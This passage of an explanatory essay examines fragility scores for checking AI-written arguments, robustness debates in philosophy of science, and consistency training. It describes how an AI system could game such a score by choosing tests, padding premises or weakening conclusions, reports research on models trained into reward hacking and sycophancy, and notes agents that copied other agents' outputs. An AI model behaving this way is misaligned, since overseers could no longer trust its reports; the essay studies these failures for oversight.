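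A simpler version ignores changes below a minimum probability, as one of the restricted fragility indices does for patients' outcomes. With a minimum of 1%, the ten-step proof would have no allowed changes and would score as perfectly robust. But a proof with 1,000 necessary steps and a 0.9% chance of error at each would get the same score, although it would almost certainly contain a mistake.

### Using the score to decide what to check

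The hospital could also check arguments that score poorly instead of rejecting them. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 arguments, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. If the score flags 70% of the wrong arguments and 30% of the correct ones, it flags 70 wrong arguments and 270 correct ones, so about 79% of the flagged arguments are correct. Of the 660 arguments it does not flag, 30 are wrong. That is an error rate of about 4.5%, compared with 10% for the full set.

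These rates correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, similar to many results for fragility methods on short questions. A score that is moderately good at finding errors can still flag more correct arguments than wrong ones when correct arguments are much more common. If only half of the 1,000 were correct, the same score would flag 350 wrong arguments and 150 correct ones, so 30% of the flagged arguments would be correct. At these rates, most flagged arguments are correct whenever more than 70% of all the arguments are.

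Rejecting all 340 flagged arguments would remove 70 wrong ones but also 270 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong argument does at least 3.9 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. This may be true of memos about dangerous drugs, but probably not of suggestions for new experiments. Checking the flagged arguments is more attractive, since the hospital would find an error in about one of every five it checked, compared with one in ten if it chose arguments at random.

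The benefit depends on how good the check is. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested AI checkers on 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Over three trials, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected an average of 2.67 valid proofs and wrongly accepted an average of 2.33 invalid ones. Sun then built a stricter checker, which writes out the details of each step, records what the step relies on, and accepts a proof only if it can verify every step. It also reconsiders any supposed error before rejecting a proof because of it. This checker caught all 10 invalid proofs but still failed to accept three valid ones.

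Sun traces all three failures to conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two of the proofs divided by numbers that experts in the field assume are positive, although the problem's literal definition allowed them to be zero. Without this convention, the checker treated a correct step as a gap. It judged the third proof correctly once Sun gave it a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. Twenty-one proofs are too few to estimate rates reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly with a simple prompt, perhaps because its training data included discussions of them.

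As a rough illustration, the table applies the stricter checker's rates to the hypothetical flags.

| What the hospital does with the 340 flagged arguments | Arguments accepted | Wrong among those accepted | Correct arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts them all | 1,000 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Rejects them all | 660 | 4.5% | 270 |
| Checks them perfectly | 930 | 3.2% | 0 |
| Checks them with the stricter checker | 856 | 3.5% | 74 |

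The imperfect check rejects more correct arguments than wrong ones, 74 against 70, but it keeps almost 200 correct arguments that rejection by score would have discarded. Adding AI checkers might help less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that their votes were worth only about two independent votes.

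A flag can also become a rejection in practice. Suppose the hospital's experts had time to check only 100 of the 340 flagged arguments. If the hospital ignored the rest, it would discard about 190 correct arguments unread. If developers used the score as a reward in training, an AI system would learn to avoid delicate arguments before any expert could check them.

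## Wrong arguments that score as robust

A fragility score reveals a weakness only if one of the tested changes exposes it. Suppose the trial behind p and the registry behind r both identified heart attacks with the same blood test, and the drug lowers the protein that the test measures without preventing any heart attacks. The test would miss many heart attacks in patients on the drug, so the memo would recommend a drug that does not work. The trial could still have a fragility index of 50, and the registry's result could survive every specification, because none of those changes replaces the blood test.

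### One flaw behind many observations

Biologists made a similar mistake in the 1950s and 1960s, when they believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They preserved the bacteria in several ways, saw mesosomes through both electron and light microscopes, and reported them in stained living cells. Biochemists purified mesosomes from several species, and research into their function continued into the 1970s. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artefact. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) traces the error to a sample-preparation technique that the different observations shared. Someone who discarded the evidence from any one microscope would still have believed in mesosomes.

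Stegenga and Menon call this "pseudorobustness" and say it can also occur when the conclusion is true. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of evidence to argue that DNA was the substance that could transform one type of bacteria into another. Critics objected that all six depended on the same purification method, and that the tests of the time could have missed up to 5% protein. The conclusion was right, but six tests that share a weak point support it less than six independent ones would.

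### Whether agreement among false models is evidence

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how strongly this type of agreement supports a conclusion. The biologist Richard Levins started the debate in 1966. All mathematical models simplify nature and are therefore partly false, so he proposed comparing several that make different simplifications, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If the models all give the same result, it probably does not come from any one simplification.

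The standard example is a model of predators and prey. Let g be the prey's growth rate, m the predators' death rate, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b their efficiency at turning prey into offspring. In the simplest model, the average number of predators is g/a and the average number of prey is m/(ab). A pesticide that kills both species lowers g and raises m, so it leaves fewer predators and more prey. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg, 2005) shows that this result, the Volterra principle, still holds when the model limits the prey's numbers or how much each predator eats. The simplest model also predicts that the two populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but that prediction fails once the prey's numbers are limited.

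The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to experiments and measurements. His *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) quotes Charles Peirce's advice that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres, not a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. The cable is stronger only if its fibres fail independently. If there is a 2% chance of a flaw that would mislead every method of a certain type, adding more methods of that type can't bring the chance that they all mislead us below 2%.

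Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that agreement among models is rarely evidence at all. They distinguished three situations:

1. We know that at least one of the models is true. Whatever they all imply must then be true.
2. We know that all the models are false. Their agreement then gives no reason to believe the result.
3. We do not know whether any of them is true. Their agreement again gives no reason to believe it.

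Levins had recommended the method for the second situation, in which all the models are partly false. Orzack and Sober added that models built around a common assumption cannot be independent.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model can be partly true. Suppose several models share a core C, differ in their simplifications V₁, V₂ and so on, and all produce the result R. If C implies R when combined with each simplification, and the simplifications cover every possibility, then C implies R whichever one holds. Observation still has to show that C is true. This answers Orzack and Sober's logical objection, but it also shows that robustness can establish little without evidence for the core. In the hospital's case, C includes the accuracy of the blood test, so varying the other premises would not test it.

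Later work has mostly been about what independence would require. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) imagines stepping on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. It would be a big coincidence if they all had the same fault, and the person's real weight explains why they agree. Models are different because nothing in nature causes them to agree the way a person's weight causes scales to agree. Harris also criticises a 2010 defence of Levins by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, who required that deriving a result from one model should not change our expectation of deriving it from the next. Models with the same core fail this condition, because deriving a result from one makes it more likely that we can derive it from another.

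One of the three, Aki Lehtinen, has since accepted this criticism, but argues in *Derivational Robustness and Independence* (2024) that robustness can still increase our confidence a little at a time. Each time modellers replace a false assumption and get the same result, they learn that this assumption was not responsible for it. High confidence requires every assumption in the models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to the result. A fragility test on an argument has the same limit, because surviving the changes that were tried rules out those ways of being wrong but gives little evidence about others.

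It therefore matters which changes an overseer tries. Schupbach argues in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that a new test adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation, even if it closely resembles earlier tests. The botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and suspected that their unusual shape was responsible. He ruled that out by repeating the experiment with other pollen, and he ruled out any explanation that required living matter by using inorganic particles. By this standard, a hundred more specifications for the registry would not help address the suspicion about the blood test, but diagnosing a few dozen patients with heart scans could settle it.

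### Improving the score without improving the argument

An AI system, or the person using it, can also make a weak argument score well. The simplest way is to choose which changes to test. If the memo's writer deleted q, r and s one at a time but never deleted p, the writer could truthfully report that no deletion had changed the memo's advice. Another way is to add harmless edits to the test. Deleting each of the four premises in turn flips the advice once, a flip rate of 25%. Adding 16 edits that only change the hospital's name would lower the rate to 5%.

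Bertran and colleagues found that AI analysts often found support for a hypothesis when told to look for it. They warn that selective reporting becomes easier when analyses take little effort, and recommend that anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis also publish its prompts and the results of alternative analyses. This makes selective reporting easier to detect, but readers still have to notice which alternatives are missing.

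Weakening the conclusion can also improve the score. Suppose the memo said only that "some evidence favours the drug". That follows from p alone or from r alone, so the premise count rises from 1 to 2. If the premises are independent, the conclusion's probability rises from 0.864 to 0.98. The weaker conclusion is safer, but the pharmacist still does not know whether to adopt the drug. Saying only that "the drug may help some patients" would make the memo even harder to overturn but less useful to the pharmacist.

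Retreating to a weaker claim is often honest. Ecologists who drop the prediction of endless cycles but keep the Volterra principle are reporting what their models support. The result of paper C, one of the ten that Gao and Xiao assessed, lost statistical significance in nearly every specification but almost always kept its direction. A claim about direction alone would have scored far better and described the data fairly. The score misleads when a reader compares a vague conclusion with a precise one as if both answered the same question. An overseer can prevent this by fixing the question beforehand, for example by requiring "adopt" or "do not adopt", and separately recording any refusal to choose. Penalising every refusal would push the system to sound certain when the evidence is weak.

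Padding an argument with redundant premises is harder to notice. Suppose the writer adds a premise p′, "a controlled study found that the drug prevents heart attacks", which describes the same trial as p in different words. The argument now needs only one of p and p′, so the minimal essential sets change from {p} and {q, r} to {p, p′} and {q, r}.

| Measure | Original memo | Memo with p restated |
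|---|---|---|
| Premise count | 1 | 2 |
| Single deletions that break the argument | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Sum of uncertainties divided by premise count | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weighted uncertainty bound | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability, treating all premises as independent | 0.864 | 0.950 |

The weighted bound does not change, because p and p′ each get half of p's old weight and contribute 0.05, which adds up to the 0.1 that p contributed alone. Padding can sometimes lower this bound too. If q had an uncertainty of 0.1 and r of 0.3, repeating q would reduce their combined contribution from 0.2 to about 0.17. The reduced bound would still hold, since the probability that q and r are both false is at most 0.1.

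The probability in the last row is wrong because it assumes that p and p′ fail together only 1% of the time, although they describe the same trial and always fail together. Under this assumption, the hospital could learn that p was false and still give the recommendation a probability of 0.864, above its threshold of 0.8.

Lehtinen's work on models describes a more general form of the same problem. If two assumptions share some content, modellers can show that neither is necessary even though the shared content is indispensable. A deletion test has this flaw if it treats p and p′ as separate premises. The remedy is to delete the underlying fact by removing every premise that depends on the trial, which returns the premise count to 1.

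Premises that the conclusion doesn't depend on are easier to handle. In the more recent *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen considers a modeller who adds "the moon is made of green cheese" to a model and derives the same result again. Lehtinen's rules don't count the new derivation as further support, because the result already followed without the addition.

### Training a model to keep its answers

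The most worrying way to improve a fragility score is to train the AI system to do well on it. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs when the wording or context of a prompt changes. It appeals to developers because it usually uses the model's own outputs as targets, so nobody has to write correct answers.

Some of these methods compare a plain prompt with a "wrapped" version that adds manipulative content, such as a user's mistaken opinion. Bias-augmented consistency training teaches the model to give the wrapped prompt the answer it gave to the plain one. Activation consistency training makes the model's internal activity similar on both. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two methods that act on other parts of the network, and reports that they perform competitively against several other kinds of manipulation. All four methods use the model's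 response to the plain prompt as the standard, so if that response is wrong, the model learns to keep it.

Making a model more consistent can raise or lower its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each in many different wordings. It answers 60% of the wordings correctly for 70 of the questions and 40% for the other 30, so its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its majority answer to each question, it will get 70 questions right and 30 wrong, and its accuracy will rise to 70%. On a harder set with the proportions reversed, accuracy would fall from 46% to 30%. The flip rate would be zero in both cases, so it could no longer help anyone find the wrong answers.

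Comparing accuracy across wordings would not reveal the problem either, because it cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from a model that gives a different wrong answer each time. Both have zero accuracy on every wording. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a paper on training models to withstand rewording, cites a warning from Chatterjee and colleagues about this limitation.

The broadest test so far found that consistency training reduced some faults and strengthened another. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven consistency methods:

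- **Reward hacking**: the model exploits flaws in how others grade its work, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests.
- **Emergent misalignment**: after training on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as reckless financial tips, the model behaves harmfully in other areas too.
- **Spurious correlation**: the model relies on an irrelevant clue, such as whether a restaurant review mentions ambience.
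- **Sycophancy**: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

The table shows how often training reduced each fault across all methods, and the average percentage-point change in the fault's rate for the two methods described above.

| Fault | Runs in which training reduced it | Activation method | Bias-augmented method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
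| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Most of these figures measure bad behaviour rather than accuracy, but the sycophancy test comes close to measuring both. In one problem, a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and asks whether that is right. The correct answer is 6, so a model that agrees is wrong. So on this task, consistency training usually made the models wrong more often.

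Africa and Mani suggest that training weakens faults that vary with the prompt and strengthens those that are already stable. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, whereas reward hacking took many forms. They also compared training answers from a small and a large model, and found about ten times more divergence for reward hacking than for sycophancy. The comparison is indirect evidence because it measures how much two models differ, not how much one model varies when someone rewords its prompt.

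In a control experiment, Africa and Mani trained some models on just one of the model's own answers to each prompt, without selecting or comparing answers. This still reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, so much of the improvement may come from retraining on the model's own outputs rather than from consistency. Sycophancy hardly changed in the control, but it rose by 7.8 points when models first revised their drafts and by 4.2 points when they kept the answer they were most confident in, so revising or selecting answers seems to have caused the increase.

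The starting model also matters. Earlier researchers found that the activation and bias-augmented methods reduce sycophancy, but they started with ordinary models whose answers to plain prompts were usually sound. Africa and Mani started with models that were already sycophantic. Even among these, training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the basic Llama models but barely changed it (−0.2) in the versions that the developer had already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards. Because they created the faults artificially, their results may not apply to faults that arise in ordinary development.

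### Defences and their limits

Someone other than the argument's author should choose the changes, preferably after the argument is final, so that the author cannot prepare for them. The separate validating agent in Gao and Xiao's pipeline, for example, rated the original researchers' main choice invalid in three of the ten papers. The separation must be enforced. In trial runs of their earlier experiment, Gao and Xiao had to isolate the agents because some found and copied other agents' outputs. An independent tester can also share the author's blind spots or miss a damaging change by chance. If one in ten of the possible changes would overturn an argument, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only one in a thousand would, the chance is 2%.

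The overseer should also model how the premises depend on one another. A practical start is to record the source of each premise and test what happens when a whole source fails. This would expose the restated trial, and also the blood test if the memo mentioned that both studies had used it. The biologists who studied mesosomes could not have recorded the source of their mistake, because they did not know that their sample preparation was creating the structures.

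Two clues from separate sources can each support a conclusion but together count against it. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective whose suspects are split equally between La Jolla, a district of San Diego, and elsewhere. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each feature is found in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others, so either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. An argument that the murderer is from La Jolla would survive the deletion of either clue, even though the full evidence makes that conclusion less likely.

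Stegenga and Menon prove that if two pieces of evidence each support a hypothesis, and are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, they support it more strongly together than either does alone. They admit that researchers can seldom confirm this independence. To confirm it, a pharmacist would have to know how often the trial and the registry would both favour a drug that does not work, which is close to what the pharmacist is trying to find out.

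Tests should also include edits that should change the answer, such as deleting p, to catch models that have learned to repeat the same answer. Developers who know the correct answer to each edited question could reward correct answers during training, whether or not the edit changes the answer. But a model can pass both kinds of test and still be wrong. For example, it could recommend the drug when the hospital's name changes and reject it when p is deleted, without ever checking the blood test.
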